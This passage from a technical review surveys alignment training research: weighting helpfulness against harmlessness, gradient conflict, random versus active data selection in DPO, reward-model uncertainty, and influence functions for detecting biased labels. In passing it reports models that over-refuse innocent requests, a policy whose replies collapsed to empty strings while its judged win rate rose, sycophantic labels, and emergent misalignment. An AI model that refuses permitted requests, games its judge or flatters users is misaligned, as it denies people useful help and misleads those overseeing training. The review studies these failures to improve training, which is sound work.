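| Safe RLHF | 5.02 | 1.83 | 68.4% |
| MGDA | 7.34 | 5.94 | 79.6% |
| GAPO, divided by length | 7.48 | 7.92 | 83.8% |
| GAPO, divided by length squared | 7.67 | 6.81 | 82.2% |

The same two models guided training and produced these scores, which may have inflated the results for every trained policy. In a separate evaluation with GPT-4o as the judge, the first version of GAPO also beat Safe RLHF. To save memory, Li and colleagues calculated the weights from only the last layer's gradients, so conflict in earlier layers did not affect the weights.

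They also built a version that lets developers choose how to weight the two rewards, and compared it with ordinary RLHF on a weighted sum of the rewards. Their version mostly did better when helpfulness had 40% or 60% of the weight. Ordinary RLHF did slightly better at 20% and 80%.

RACO, Chen and colleagues' method for DPO, also starts from weights that the developer chooses. It builds on CAGrad, which *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) introduced. CAGrad takes the weighted sum of the gradients and searches nearby for the update that maximises the smallest gain across all the objectives. The update can differ from the sum by at most c times the sum's length, where c is a constant between 0 and 1.

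With equal weights and the longer g₂, the weighted sum is (−0.4, 1.2), which makes helpfulness worse. If c is 0.4, CAGrad can move up to 0.51 from that point. It moves the full distance in the direction of helpfulness, to (0.11, 1.2), which improves helpfulness slightly and still improves harmlessness a lot.

Chen and colleagues found that this correction could work against the developer's priorities. When one objective had 80% of the weight, CAGrad often gave most of the correction to the other. Their variant, CAGrad-Clip, caps each objective's weight in the correction at the weight the developer gave it. For example, if the developer's weights are 0.8 and 0.2 and CAGrad's correction weights are 0.3 and 0.7, clipping changes the correction weights to 0.3 and 0.2. The minor objective's share of the correction falls from 70% to 40%. The algorithm then restores the correction to its full length.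 Because of this rescaling, clipping has no effect when CAGrad gives the minor objective all of the correction.

The test of RACO used 92,858 pairs of Reddit summaries, and the better summary was also the longer one in 60% of them. With unequal weights, two rival methods generally improved the main objective but worsened the other, while RACO improved both. RACO also gave better trade-offs than one of these rivals, DPO with a plain weighted sum, at all five settings of the weights. Clipping helped most at weights of 80/20 and made little difference at 50/50.

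The safety results on BeaverTails are more mixed. GPT-5.1 compared RACO's responses with those of each competing method on four models, with instructions to put harmlessness first. With equal weight on helpfulness and harmlessness, RACO's win rate ranged from 47.0% to 71.1% and was below 50% in three of the eight comparisons. With 80% of the weight on helpfulness, RACO won all eight, with win rates from 53.0% to 76.5%.

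The convergence proof shows that RACO can only converge to critical points of the ordinary weighted loss, where plain weighted training could also converge. RACO's advantage must therefore come from reaching a better critical point or from making more progress in a limited amount of training.

### Putting harmlessness first

With all these weighted methods, enough helpfulness can outweigh some harm. In *SPA*, Huang, Wang and Zhang (2026) reject that trade-off for high-stakes requests, such as questions from people thinking about self-harm. Their alternative, priority alignment, requires the model to reach a harmlessness threshold before training starts to improve its helpfulness.

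Fully optimising one objective before the next isn't practical for a neural network, so SPA builds the order into preference pairs. The model writes several responses to each prompt, scores them on both objectives, and uses them to write a refined response. SPA drops the prompt unless the refined response beats all the others on both scores. When it forms pairs from the responses it keeps, it prefers the more harmless response and uses helpfulness only to break ties.

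On PKU-SafeRLHF, Llama-3.1-8B's harmlessness rose from 9.62 to 9.90 and its helpfulness rose from 5.23 to 7.14, as scored by GPT-4o. A rival method that merges models trained on different objectives also reached 9.90 for harmlessness, but only 6.17 for helpfulness. On WildGuard, a set of safety prompts that this model hadn't trained on, harmlessness rose from 8.22 to 9.29, but helpfulness fell from 6.11 to 5.26.

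The rule for forming pairs omits the threshold in the definition. Of the three replies to the manipulation request in Vu and colleagues' experiments, the rule would prefer the safest refusal to the useful advice, which scored slightly lower on harmlessness. If the model used only a few coarse scores, these two replies might tie, and the rule would then prefer the more helpful one. With finer scores, ties would be rare and the pairs would mostly train for harmlessness alone. A threshold would avoid this problem because the rule would prefer the more helpful of any two replies that passed it.

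SPA also relies on the model's new, refined responses, so it is as much evidence for rewriting the data as for a strict order of priorities.

### Whether fixed weights do as well

The main reason to doubt gradient surgery comes from experiments with well-tuned fixed weights. In *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?*, Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues (2022) trained models to translate English into two languages at once. They compared five specialised methods, including PCGrad and MGDA, with plain training runs in which the share of French examples ranged from 10% to 90%. With French and Chinese, the results of every specialised method fell on the trade-off curve from plain training. In most runs, the weights that the specialised methods chose hardly changed during training.

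Calculating a separate gradient for each language also slowed training from about 12 steps per second to about 5. When Xin and colleagues spent that time on a model with four times as many layers instead, the deeper model gave better trade-offs throughout. They found that a coarse search over learning rates caused six to seven times as much variation as changing the random seed, so a new method can look better just because the method it was compared with had a badly chosen learning rate.

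Gama and Grassi (2025), in *Uniform Loss vs. Specialized Optimization*, repeated the comparison on harder problems involving images and molecules. The table gives the average change in performance relative to training a separate model for each task.

| Problem | Equal weights | Chosen fixed weights | Best specialised method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | −9.0% | −3.3% | −2.1% |
| Street scenes | −5.3% | 0.1% | 0.6% |
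| Molecules | −135.7% | −53.7% | −53.6% |

Specialised methods easily beat equal weights, but fixed weights that Gama and Grassi took from those methods' own runs did nearly as well. The methods were therefore useful mainly for finding good weights. Without them, a developer needs several training runs to find good weights, as *AutoScale* (2025) points out. With only helpfulness and harmlessness to balance, about five runs may be enough.

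In theory, fixed weights can miss some good compromises. *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* (2023) notes that they can reach every best trade-off if all the losses are convex, but the losses of neural networks aren't. Suppose the only three achievable models score (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4) on the two objectives. No choice of weights gives the third model the highest weighted score, because one of the extremes always gets at least 5. A developer might still want the third. Xin and colleagues saw no sign of such missed compromises in translation, though preference training could be different.

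Chen and colleagues' comparison is the most relevant to alignment, because they also varied the fixed weights and RACO still did better on summaries. This makes a modest benefit plausible. A stricter test would also give plain weighted DPO the extra compute that separate gradients require, perhaps by using a larger model.

### How well a batch can measure conflict

A developer who wants to use gradient conflict to choose data, rather than to adjust training, also needs to measure it reliably. *Decentralized Instruction Tuning* (2026) compared gradients averaged over 200 examples with gradients averaged over 1,000 examples from the same dataset. Both averages estimate the same gradient, but their average cosine across 100 visual instruction tasks was 0.847, with a standard deviation of 0.106.

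This kind of noise pulls the measured conflict towards zero when the two objectives' gradients come from different examples, as they do in Anthropic's data. If the noise averages out in the usual way, a true cosine of −0.5 would be measured as between −0.1 and −0.2 with 32 examples per objective. The sign might still be correct, but a threshold on the size of the cosine would depend on the batch size as much as on the conflict.

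When the same pairs have both labels, the cosine may add no information beyond the labels, even for a whole batch. At the start of DPO, if the gradients of different pairs are equally long and point in unrelated directions, the cosine for a batch is the share of pairs on which the objectives agree minus the share on which they conflict, which a developer could count from the labels. For the Reddit summaries, that would be 40% minus 60%, or −0.2.

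Serious trade-offs can also exist without a negative cosine between gradients. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (2026) studies models that refuse innocent requests because they resemble harmful ones. It treats harmful requests, ordinary requests and wrongly refused requests as three objectives, and finds that the link between safety training and wrongful refusal need not appear as a negative cosine between their average gradients. When it doesn't, PCGrad makes no correction, and a developer searching for negative cosines would miss the problem.

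Conflict may be rare in other kinds of training. In *PiKE*, Li, Deng and colleagues (2025) pretrained language models with up to a billion parameters on several languages, or on English text from several domains. The cosine similarity between different languages' gradients seldom fell below −0.1, and PCGrad performed about as well as plain mixing. However, helpfulness and harmlessness sometimes require opposite behaviour on the same prompt, which predicting text in Hindi and in German does not.

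Some evidence suggests that gradients predict performance at a coarse level. In Gama and Grassi's experiments, the average cosine between each task's gradient and the overall direction was about 0.7 on the problems where equal weights were good enough, and about 0.3 on the molecules, where equal weights did worst. But Royer, Blankevoort and Ehteshami Bejnordi (2023), in *Scalarization for Multi-Task and Multi-Domain Learning at Scale*, found that conflict hardly changed with model size or task weights, although both affected performance. Neither result shows that a conflicting *example* needs more data.

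### Conflict is greatest where training has finished

Even a perfect measurement would have a deeper problem. With two objectives, the cosine between their gradients is −1, its lowest possible value, at any Pareto-critical point where neither gradient is zero. A point is Pareto-critical when some weighted average of the objectives' gradients is zero, and two nonzero gradients can average to zero only if they point in exactly opposite directions.

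Suppose a model has two parameters, helpfulness is best at (−1, 0), harmlessness is best at (1, 0), and each loss grows with the squared distance from its best point. If the model starts at (0, 3), it can improve on both objectives by moving straight down. The cosine between the gradients is 0.8 at the start and falls to 0 at (0, 1), −0.6 at (0, 0.5), and −1 at (0, 0), where no small step helps both. The measured conflict increases throughout, even though training is going as well as it can.

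A developer who bought labels wherever the cosine was most negative would therefore spend the most where training could do no more. *SPICE* (2026), a method for choosing training examples, provides related evidence. The more an example's gradient opposed the average direction, the less the example added to a measure of the information in the selected data, with a rank correlation of −0.79. That measure isn't the same as the trained model's quality, and many of the conflicting examples carried a lot of information of their own.

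Conflict may be a better guide to which parameters to change than to where data is needed. Before safety training begins, *Safety-Utility Conflicts Are Not Global* (2026) measures conflict in each of a model's attention heads, the components that pass information between words. Most of the loss in general capabilities came from updating a small group of heads with high conflict, so a developer can update the others instead, without collecting new labels.

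The reply to the Pareto-critical argument is that training has reached its limit only for this model and this data. An optimiser working on fixed pairs can only trade between the responses they contain. Suppose the data for the manipulation request contains only the refusal, which scored −6.06 on helpfulness and 19.00 on harmlessness, and a compliant answer that scores 8 and −20. A policy that gives each half the time averages 0.97 and −0.5. Changing the weights makes one response more common and the other rarer. The advice on empathy and communication, at 6.97 and 17.88, is far better than the even mixture, but no weighting of the existing pair would train the policy to write it.

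Unless the policy sometimes writes such replies already, someone has to add them. The red-team prompts in Safe RLHF and the refined responses in SPA both expanded the data available to the optimiser.

Like new data, a larger model can improve the available trade-offs, as Xin and colleagues found. A developer can't tell from a cosine of −1 which of the two is needed, or whether either would help. A developer could test this by writing new replies for a few hundred high-conflict prompts and as many random ones, adding each set to the data separately, and retraining with the same range of weights. If conflict shows where data is missing, the high-conflict set should improve the trade-offs more.

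## The case for choosing prompts at random

The random prompts serve as a control in such a test, but a developer could also train on them. Choosing prompts at random takes almost no computation and produces a varied sample without relying on a score. Defenders of random selection argue that choosing data by such scores improves the trained model too little to justify the extra computation.

### Random choice against active selection in online DPO

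Oh and colleagues tested this with online DPO, in which the policy writes responses, a judge labels them, and the policy trains on the labels before writing more. They took prompts for harmlessness and helpfulness from Anthropic's dataset, and prompts for instruction following from UltraFeedback. The four policies had 1.7 to 7 billion parameters. The judges ranged from a small, weak reward model called DeBERTa to GPT-5.

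Their active rule first keeps the prompts with the highest estimated entropy, which is the average of −log π over responses sampled from the policy. The policy's responses to these prompts are the least predictable, although long responses also raise the estimate. The rule then selects the pairs from those prompts with the largest implicit reward margin, which is the gap between the two responses' values of β log(π/π₀). Random choice drew pairs from the same pool of responses and used the same number of labels and training steps.

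The table gives all the results with GPT-5 models as judges. Each figure is how often the judge preferred the trained policy to the same policy before DPO, averaged over three runs.

| Task | Policy | Judge | Random | Active |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmlessness | Llama-3.2-3B | GPT-5-mini | 85.5% | 78.5% |
| Harmlessness | Qwen3-1.7B | GPT-5-mini | 85.1% | 66.4% |
| Harmlessness | Gemma-2B | GPT-5-mini | 68.5% | 65.1% |
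| Instruction following | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5 | 54.7% | 49.0% |
| Instruction following | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-mini | 58.1% | 51.6% |
| Instruction following | Qwen2.5-7B | GPT-5-nano | 53.4% | 49.1% |

Random choice won all six comparisons, and it had the higher average in 17 of the 27 combinations of task, policy and judge. But three runs per setting are too few to reliably detect small differences. If win rates vary by about 3 points between runs, which is fairly typical here, detecting a 2-point difference with 80% probability would take about 35 runs of each method. The results are evidence against a large, general benefit from this rule, but they don't rule out a small one.

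Oh and colleagues think random choice does well because the policy's own responses are already relevant and a strong pretrained model needs little steering. The second stage of their rule may also use labels inefficiently. At a margin of 3, the policy gives one response a 95% chance of being better. DPO then gives the pair a weight of 0.05 if the label agrees with the policy and 0.95 if it disagrees. If the label agrees with the policy on 80% of such pairs, their average weight is 0.23, compared with 0.5 for a pair on which the policy has no preference.

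Active selection also took much longer, with one cycle of selection and training taking 181 seconds on an H200, a data-centre GPU, compared with 9 seconds for random choice. As with OGC-DPO, whether this matters depends on who supplies the labels. If the GPU rents for $4 an hour, the extra 172 seconds cost about 19 cents, which would buy 19 or more labels from a model but cover only a fifth of the price of one from a person.

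### Training runs that collapsed

Active selection did appear to preserve the models' general abilities better. Oh and colleagues tested each policy on seven standard benchmarks to see whether DPO had damaged these abilities. On harmlessness, Gemma-2B with random choice lost an average of 9.55 points when the judge was Beaver, a reward model from the Safe RLHF project, and 12.35 when the judge was DeBERTa. With active selection, the changes were +0.06 and −0.39, respectively.

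With Beaver, two of the three random runs probably lost almost nothing and one lost 28 points, which would produce both the average and the standard deviation of 15.9 points. In one of Gemma's runs with Beaver, the typical reply shrank from 206 characters to an empty string within 500 training steps, while the judged win rate rose above 70%.

Oh and colleagues suggest that active selection may steady training when a model is prone to collapse, but the evidence is thin. If each setting with an average loss above 9 points counts as one failed run out of three, random choice had about six collapses and active selection about three, out of 81 runs each. Random choice had three collapses on harmlessness and active selection had none, but both had three on instruction following. The difference could easily be luck. A developer can also catch a policy that has stopped answering by reading a few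 of its replies during training, which takes less work than scoring every candidate pair.

### What an ensemble's disagreement measures

The entropy in this experiment came from a single policy. Ensemble disagreement instead comes from several reward models, which differ in their training data or their random starting weights and may learn different rules where the labels leave a question open. If K models give a response the scores r₁ to r_K, with mean r̄, the usual measure of their disagreement is the standard deviation:

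u = √( Σ (rₖ − r̄)² / (K − 1) )

Researchers also apply this to pairs, using each model's probability that the first response is better. Suppose five reward models judge three pairs.

| Pair | Probabilities from the five models | Mean | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two equally good recipes | 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| Two replies to an unfamiliar request | 0.90, 0.10, 0.80, 0.20, 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.35 |
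| A long wrong answer and a short right one | 0.90, 0.92, 0.88, 0.91, 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.02 |

The recipes and the unfamiliar request have the same mean, so a rule that used only the mean would treat them alike. But the models agree that the recipes are equally good, so a label on them would be close to random, whereas a label on the unfamiliar request could show which of the models has learned the right rule. In the third pair, all five models make the same mistake, so their disagreement is close to zero and the ensemble misses the error, as PACS does.

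Reward models can also appear to disagree when their predictions are the same, because only the gap between two scores affects a prediction. If one model scores two responses 1 and 0 and another scores them 11 and 10, their predictions are identical, yet the standard deviation of each response's scores is about 7. *RewardUQ* (2026), a comparison of uncertainty methods for reward models, recommends adding a loss term that keeps scores centred on zero, and notes that researchers often overlook this step.

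### How well disagreement predicts mistakes

In *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, Gleave and Irving (2022) used ensemble disagreement to choose among the human comparisons of Reddit summaries that Chen and colleagues later used to test RACO. At each step they drew 16 comparisons at random and revealed the label of the one that ranked highest, until they had 4,096 labels. They tried ranking comparisons by the variance of the ensemble's probabilities, by how close the prediction was to 50%, and by a randomised rule called Thompson sampling. None of these methods produced a significantly more accurate reward model than random choice.

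To find out why, Gleave and Irving trained a model on all the human labels and used it as an oracle whose exact probabilities they knew. They then compared the ensemble's variance on each pair with its actual error. The rank correlation was about 0.25 for an ensemble of three and never rose above 0.36, even with 42 members. They suspect that the members were too similar because they all started from one pretrained language model.

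Poor uncertainty estimates may not be the full explanation. The correlation of 0.36 between variance and error is weak but usable. If both followed a normal distribution, the pair with the highest variance out of 16 would have an error about 0.6 standard deviations above average. The experiment also left little room for any method to outperform the others. Even when trained on the full dataset, the reward model agreed with the human labels only 61.8% of the time, when guessing would score 50%. Gleave and Irving caution that newly written pairs might be more informative than any in a fixed collection.

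Their suspicion about shared pretraining remains largely untested. *RewardUQ* compares four methods: an ensemble of small networks on top of a frozen language model, an ensemble of adapters that adjust the whole model, random dropout of some of the model's units, and a Bayesian linear layer. Its main score rewards confident correct predictions and penalises confident wrong ones. No method was consistently best, and the size and earlier training of the starting model mattered more than the choice of method. The methods that keep the language model frozen did much better when it had already been trained to score responses. None of the ensembles combined separately pretrained models. Kim and colleagues' finding that different models often choose the same wrong answer suggests that doing so would help only partly. *RewardUQ* also doesn't test whether better uncertainty estimates lead to better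 labels.

Disagreement looks somewhat more useful in more recent models. In *Can You Trust Your Preference Models?*, Formenti, Agrawal and Garg (2026) trained five preference models on separate portions of UltraFeedback, all starting from the same 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model. A larger model, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, supplied the labels. The ensemble's average prediction matched the label 92.0% of the time on the tenth of held-out pairs with the least disagreement, and 59.4% of the time on the tenth with the most. When an incorrect prediction was compared with a correct one, the incorrect one had higher disagreement in 67% of cases.

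A simpler measure, how close the average prediction was to 50%, did better. Ranking pairs this way put the incorrect one first in 70.7% of cases. The tenth of pairs closest to 50% had an error rate of 47.5%, compared with 40.6% for the tenth with the most disagreement and 24.3% overall. Disagreement therefore helps find mistakes, but the average prediction, which any ensemble already produces, helps find more. Some of those extra mistakes may be on pairs of nearly equal responses, where it hardly matters which one is preferred.

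Formenti and colleagues then trained two language models to produce pairs that expose the ensemble's mistakes. They set this up as a Stackelberg game, in which the Leader answers a prompt first and the Follower reads that answer and writes an alternative. Training rewards the Follower for increasing the ensemble's disagreement on the pair and the Leader for reducing it. The researchers flagged every pair on which the ensemble disagreed more than it did on 90% of the untrained models' pairs. After training, 9.6% of all generated pairs were both flagged and wrongly ranked by the ensemble, up from 4.4%.

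Those rates are per generated pair, but the developer pays per label. Among flagged pairs, 29.7% of those from the trained models exposed a mistake, compared with about 44% of those from the untrained models (roughly 10% of the untrained models' pairs were flagged, and 4.4% were both flagged and wrong). Random pairs from the untrained models exposed a mistake 34.3% of the time. By this measure, selecting by disagreement from the untrained models' pairs beat random choice, but playing the game and then selecting did worse. Many of the mistakes on the untrained models' pairs may be near-ties, which would make random choice look better than it is. Formenti and colleagues haven't tested whether correcting the mistakes makes the ensemble more reliable.

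### Choosing responses instead of prompts

The best evidence against random choice comes from a study that used every prompt. Melikidze, Schneider and colleagues (2026), in *ActiveUltraFeedback*, had 30 open models answer each of about 60,000 UltraFeedback prompts. Each of nine selection rules picked two of the 30 answers to a prompt, and a large judge model decided which was better. The researchers then trained the same 8-billion-parameter model separately on each rule's data.

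The table shows six of the rules. The DPO column gives the average gain in points across four benchmarks, covering mathematics, instruction following, truthfulness and general chat. The last column gives the gain on a benchmark for reward models.

| How the rule picks two answers | Gain with DPO | Gain as a reward model |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 4.6 | 27.8 |
| The most uncertain comparison (InfoMax) | 1.6 | 29.7 |
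| Two answers that could each be the best (DTS) | 2.3 | 22.4 |
| One that could be the best and one that could be the worst (DRTS) | 12.7 | 31.2 |
| The largest plausible gap in quality (DeltaUCB) | 12.0 | 33.9 |
| A 32-billion-parameter model's answer over a 0.6-billion one's (DeltaQwen) | 13.7 | 10.0 |

InfoMax, which selects only for uncertainty, did worse than random choice for DPO. For reward model training, it beat random choice by less than the 2 points that Melikidze and colleagues treat as significant. Rules that selected for a large gap in quality did far better than random choice. Using 5,000 to 10,000 pairs chosen by DRTS or DeltaUCB gave better results than using 60,000 random ones.

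DeltaQwen's result is the most informative because the method uses no labels. It assumes that the larger model's answer is better, and it still gave the highest DPO score. If the policy learns so much from pairs with predictable labels, most of the benefit can't come from the information in the label. It probably comes from training on a very good answer paired with a clearly worse one. Random choice often pairs two middling answers, and DTS often pairs two strong ones. Assuming that the larger model's answer is better works less well for reward models, which need more varied comparisons than the same two models can provide.

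This study's results support choosing responses carefully but give no reason to choose prompts carefully. A developer could draw prompts at random, gather answers from many models, and label the pair with the largest expected gap for each prompt. This reduces labeling but still requires generating 30 answers for every two that the policy trains on.

Choosing pairs by their quality gap could miss the pairs that conflict-based methods are meant to find. The judge in *ActiveUltraFeedback* averaged four scores, none of which measured harmlessness. If a developer added harmlessness to the average, an equal disadvantage in safety would cancel one reply's large advantage in helpfulness, leaving no gap between the two replies. The rule would then favor pairs on which the objectives agree, much as Xu and colleagues' filter does.

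### Why the studies disagree

Zhao and Jun tested an uncertainty rule that subtracts the size of the estimated score gap from the width of the gap's confidence interval. In their tests on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, data chosen by this rule produced a more accurate reward model than data chosen at random or by four other rules, averaged over 50 runs. The reward model was also better at picking the best of eight replies to new prompts, although some of the differences were within the margin of error.

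| Study | Source of responses | Labels bought | Source of labels | Selection compared with random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gleave and Irving | Existing summaries | 4,096 | People | No significant difference |
| Zhao and Jun | Existing chatbot replies | Batches of 50 | People | More accurate reward model |
| Melikidze and colleagues | 30 models | Up to about 60,000 | A judge model | Much better for quality gaps, worse with DPO for uncertainty |
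| Oh and colleagues | The policy itself | About 10,000 | Reward models and GPT-5 models | No consistent gain |

Both studies with human labels used fixed collections of pairs, so the source of the labels can't explain why they disagree. The type of reward model might explain it. Zhao and Jun froze the language model and trained only a linear layer on top, for which standard statistical formulas estimate uncertainty fairly well. Gleave and Irving retrained the whole network, where no such formula applies. Another possible reason is that Zhao and Jun's rule combines two signals that Gleave and Irving tried separately.

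In theory, such a rule can need far fewer labels. Suppose 99 of 100 unrelated questions have a score gap of 1 and the other has a gap of 0.1. A rule that uses only the width of the interval spreads its labels almost evenly, much as random choice would, and needs a number proportional to 100 / 0.1², or 10,000. Zhao and Jun's rule stops labeling the clear cases early and needs a number proportional to 100 + 1 / 0.1², or 200. But the whole saving comes from settling one near-tie, and a user would hardly notice the difference.

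Melikidze and colleagues found much more to gain than Oh and colleagues did, probably because their responses varied more. Thirty models of very different sizes produce some excellent answers and some terrible ones. Responses sampled from a single policy are much more alike, so even a perfect rule can't improve as much on random choice.

The label budget matters most for rare requests. Suppose one prompt in 1,000 involves a particular kind of harm. A random sample of 300 prompts misses it 74% of the time, and a sample of 1,800 misses it 17% of the time. A sample of 10,000 contains about ten examples and almost never misses it. Experiments with large budgets, such as Oh and colleagues', therefore make random choice look better than it would be for a developer who can afford only a few hundred human labels.

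An average win rate would also fail to show the difference, because a selection rule that fixed every response to that kind of request could raise the win rate over all prompts by at most 0.1 points. None of these four studies reports how well the trained policy handles rare harms, where selection could help most. Their results support choosing at random much more strongly for ordinary helpfulness than for safety.

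A developer who already knows the categories of harm can simply sample prompts at random within each one. Dividing 300 labels evenly among the 19 categories in PKU-SafeRLHF gives 15 or 16 labels for each, however rare the category is. This method requires no uncertainty estimates, but it can't find a category that nobody has thought of.

### The missing test of conflict

Oh and colleagues trained for harmlessness and helpfulness in separate experiments, with one label per pair, and didn't measure conflict between the two objectives. For Anthropic's prompts, they instructed GPT-5 models to give a single verdict covering helpfulness, harmlessness, accuracy and other qualities. A safer reply could lose to a more helpful one with no record that the two goals had conflicted.

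Oh and colleagues' negative result is relevant to OGC-DPO when its estimators return about 0.5 for most pairs, because the residual then ranks pairs in the same order as the implicit reward margin. Accurate estimators would do this on UltraFeedback and HelpSteer. When the labels are more reliable, OGC-DPO can find pairs on which the policy is confidently wrong about one objective, which the margin can't identify. The negative result is therefore compatible with OGC-DPO's lead over random choice on PKU-SafeRLHF and with SHF-CAS's lead at every threshold.

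A direct test would use responses from a single policy, with separate labels for helpfulness and harmlessness, at least some of them from people. One group of runs would choose questions by a conflict score. The others would choose questions at random, choose pairs of responses at random and buy both labels, or choose at random within categories of harm. These groups would all get the same number of labels and training steps. Another group should choose at random and get extra labels equal in cost to computing the conflict score, since a developer could spend the money that way instead.

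The researchers would then report helpfulness and harmlessness separately, use as many test prompts for rare harms as for common ones, and check general abilities for signs of collapse. They would also need to repeat the training, not just the evaluation. If results vary by 3 points between runs, about six runs per group would give an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point advantage for choosing prompts by conflict over any one of the alternatives.

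## Whether data valuation can trace lost safety or helpfulness to single examples

Choosing prompts by conflict can work better than choosing them at random only if particular examples cause the conflict. If the training run as a whole causes it, a developer who removes or relabels a few pairs will just get a slightly different compromise between safety and helpfulness.

*Safety Training May Persist Through Helpfulness Optimization in LLM Agents* (2026) gives some support to the idea that the whole training run, rather than single examples, is responsible for lost safety or helpfulness. It studied agents, which are language models that use tools on a user's behalf. Across all its training configurations, safer models were less helpful, with an R² of 0.77 (a correlation of about −0.88). Even training for both goals at once produced a model that fell on the same trend line. Yet the training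 data included responses from models that scored highly on both goals with a simple approach. An agent that gathered information and then offered the user clear options, without acting itself, usually scored perfectly on safety and highly on helpfulness.

So having good examples in the data doesn't guarantee a model that is both helpful and harmless. But comparing whole configurations doesn't tell a developer which examples made the models less helpful or less safe, or whether removing some would have improved the trade-off. That requires a value for each example.

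### Leave-one-out value and the influence function

The most direct way to measure an example's effect is to train the model with and without it, then compare the two models on a validation set, which contains examples held back from training. The example's leave-one-out value is the validation loss without it minus the validation loss with it, so a positive value means the example helped.

Measuring each pair's effect by retraining without it would take 10,001 training runs for 10,000 pairs, including one on the full dataset. Removing a single pair would also change the model so little that random variation between runs would usually hide the effect.

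An influence function estimates the same quantity from a single trained model. Suppose the developer gives example d slightly more weight in the training loss. The best parameters shift a little, which changes the validation loss at the rate

I(d) = −∇L_val(θ)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇ℓ(d; θ)

Here θ stands for the trained parameters, ∇ℓ(d; θ) is the gradient of the example's own loss, and H is the Hessian, a matrix of second derivatives that measures how sharply the training loss curves in each direction. Multiplying by the inverse of H makes the estimated shift larger in directions where the loss is flat, because the rest of the data constrains the parameters little there. The dot product with ∇L_val, the gradient of the validation loss, gives the effect of the shift on that loss.

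With this formula, a positive influence means that the example raises the loss. Other papers, such as *Towards Robust Influence Functions with Flat Validation Minima* (2025), reverse the sign, so that influence is positive when *removing* the example raises the loss. The negated value, −I(d), is easier to work with because it is positive for examples that lower the loss. Dividing it by the number of training examples gives an estimate of the leave-one-out value.

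### Two validation sets

A developer with one validation set for helpfulness and another for harmlessness can give every training example two values. In a model with two parameters and a curvature of 1 in every direction, H is the identity matrix, so each value is the dot product of the example's gradient and a validation gradient. Suppose the validation gradients are (1, 0) for helpfulness and (−0.6, 0.8) for harmlessness.

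| What the label prefers | Gradient | Helpfulness value | Harmlessness value | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe, useful advice over a bare refusal | (1, 2) | 1.0 | 1.0 | A good example for both goals |
| A senator's home address over a refusal | (2, 0) | 2.0 | −1.2 | Helpfulness at the expense of safety |
| A refusal over a careful answer to a medical question | (−1, 1) | −1.0 | 1.4 | Safety at the expense of helpfulness |
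| A wrong and dangerous answer over a good one | (−0.5, −1) | −0.5 | −0.5 | A labelling mistake |

The four examples together contribute 1.5 to helpfulness and 0.7 to harmlessness. Without the dangerous answer, the totals rise to 2.0 and 1.2. Without the senator's address, they become −0.5 and 1.9, and without the medical refusal, 2.5 and −0.7. Only removing the dangerous answer, which is a mistake, improves both totals. Rather than remove the address or the refusal, the developer would do better to look for a reply that scores well on both goals.

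These signs are informative only if the two validation gradients aren't opposed. If the harmlessness gradient were (−1, 0), the harmlessness values would be −1, −2, 1 and 0.5, and every example, including the mistake, would look like a trade-off.

A developer should expect something close to this after training fully on both objectives, because the two training gradients are opposed at a Pareto-critical point. The validation gradients will be nearly opposed too if the validation examples resemble the training examples. The influence function's derivation assumes that training has reached the minimum of the combined loss, which is a Pareto-critical point. A long list of examples with mixed signs may therefore show only that training has finished. Calculating the values at earlier checkpoints (copies of the model saved during training) should reduce the problem, although the formula is less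 exact there.

An example labelled for harmlessness can have a positive helpfulness value, depending on which kind of helpfulness the validation set covers. *Understanding Helpfulness and Harmless Tension in Reward Models* reports that reward models trained on harmlessness beat those trained on helpfulness on adversarial helpfulness tests, which penalise answers that look helpful but are misleading or imprecise.

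### Finding biased labels

Min, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Impact of Human Feedback via Influence Functions*, tested whether influence could find bad labels in the helpfulness part of Anthropic's dataset. They took 15,000 pairs and flipped 6.56% of the labels to favour the longer reply. In a second experiment, they flipped 4.17% to favour the more sycophantic reply (the one that flattered or agreed with the user more). Each time, they trained a reward model on the corrupted data and calculated each pair's influence on a small validation set of good replies, which were concise in the first experiment and unsycophantic in the second.

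They measured accuracy by the AUC, the probability that a randomly chosen flipped label looks more harmful than a randomly chosen unflipped one. Guessing gives 0.5. Influence reached 0.80 for length and 0.71 for sycophancy, compared with 0.62 and 0.59 for the best of four simpler scores. At the same false-alarm rate, influence also caught more flipped labels than GPT-4o did.

An AUC of 0.80 still means many false alarms when bad labels are rare. To catch 80% of the labels flipped for length, the developer would also have to flag about a third of the others. In a dataset of 15,000, the developer would flag about 5,500 labels, and roughly 790 of them, or one in seven, would be flipped.

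Some of those false alarms may be real mistakes that were already in the data. When Min and colleagues applied the method to the original dataset, human reviewers judged 47 of the 100 most harmful-looking labels to be wrong, compared with 13 of 100 random ones. Of the other 53 harmful-looking labels, they judged 38 to be correct and 15 to be ties. Automatically flipping all 100 would fix 47 labels and spoil 38, so influence is much more useful here for choosing which labels a person should check than for flipping them automatically.

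The results depend heavily on the validation set. Fifty examples were enough, but drawing them from HelpSteer2 instead of Anthropic's data lowered the AUC for length from 0.80 to 0.62. The choice of examples also determines which labels count as harmful. Flipping the worst 6.56% of labels in the corrupted dataset raised the reward model's accuracy on concise replies from 49.9% to 59.4%, about what the uncorrupted data gave. Flipping 50% more labels raised it to 64.1%, but accuracy on a matching set of verbose replies fell throughout, from 44.9% to 38.1%. The influence scores don't indicate when to stop. If a harmlessness validation set contained mostly flat refusals, the same procedure would treat thoughtful answers to risky questions as labelling errors.

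Min and colleagues studied only helpfulness data and only reward models, so their accuracy may not carry over to harmlessness data or to a policy. Deleting the examples and retraining is a firmer test. *The Unequal Influence of Bad Advice* (2026) does this for emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on a narrow set of bad examples starts to misbehave more widely. It removes the most or least influential examples and trains 12 models on each filtered dataset. The main alternative to influence that it tests is WildGuard, an existing safety classifier. WildGuard labels the bad training examples unsafe, and its probabilities add a lot of information about which ones are unsafe. A developer should probably try a classifier like this before computing per-example gradients.

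### Combining influence with uncertainty

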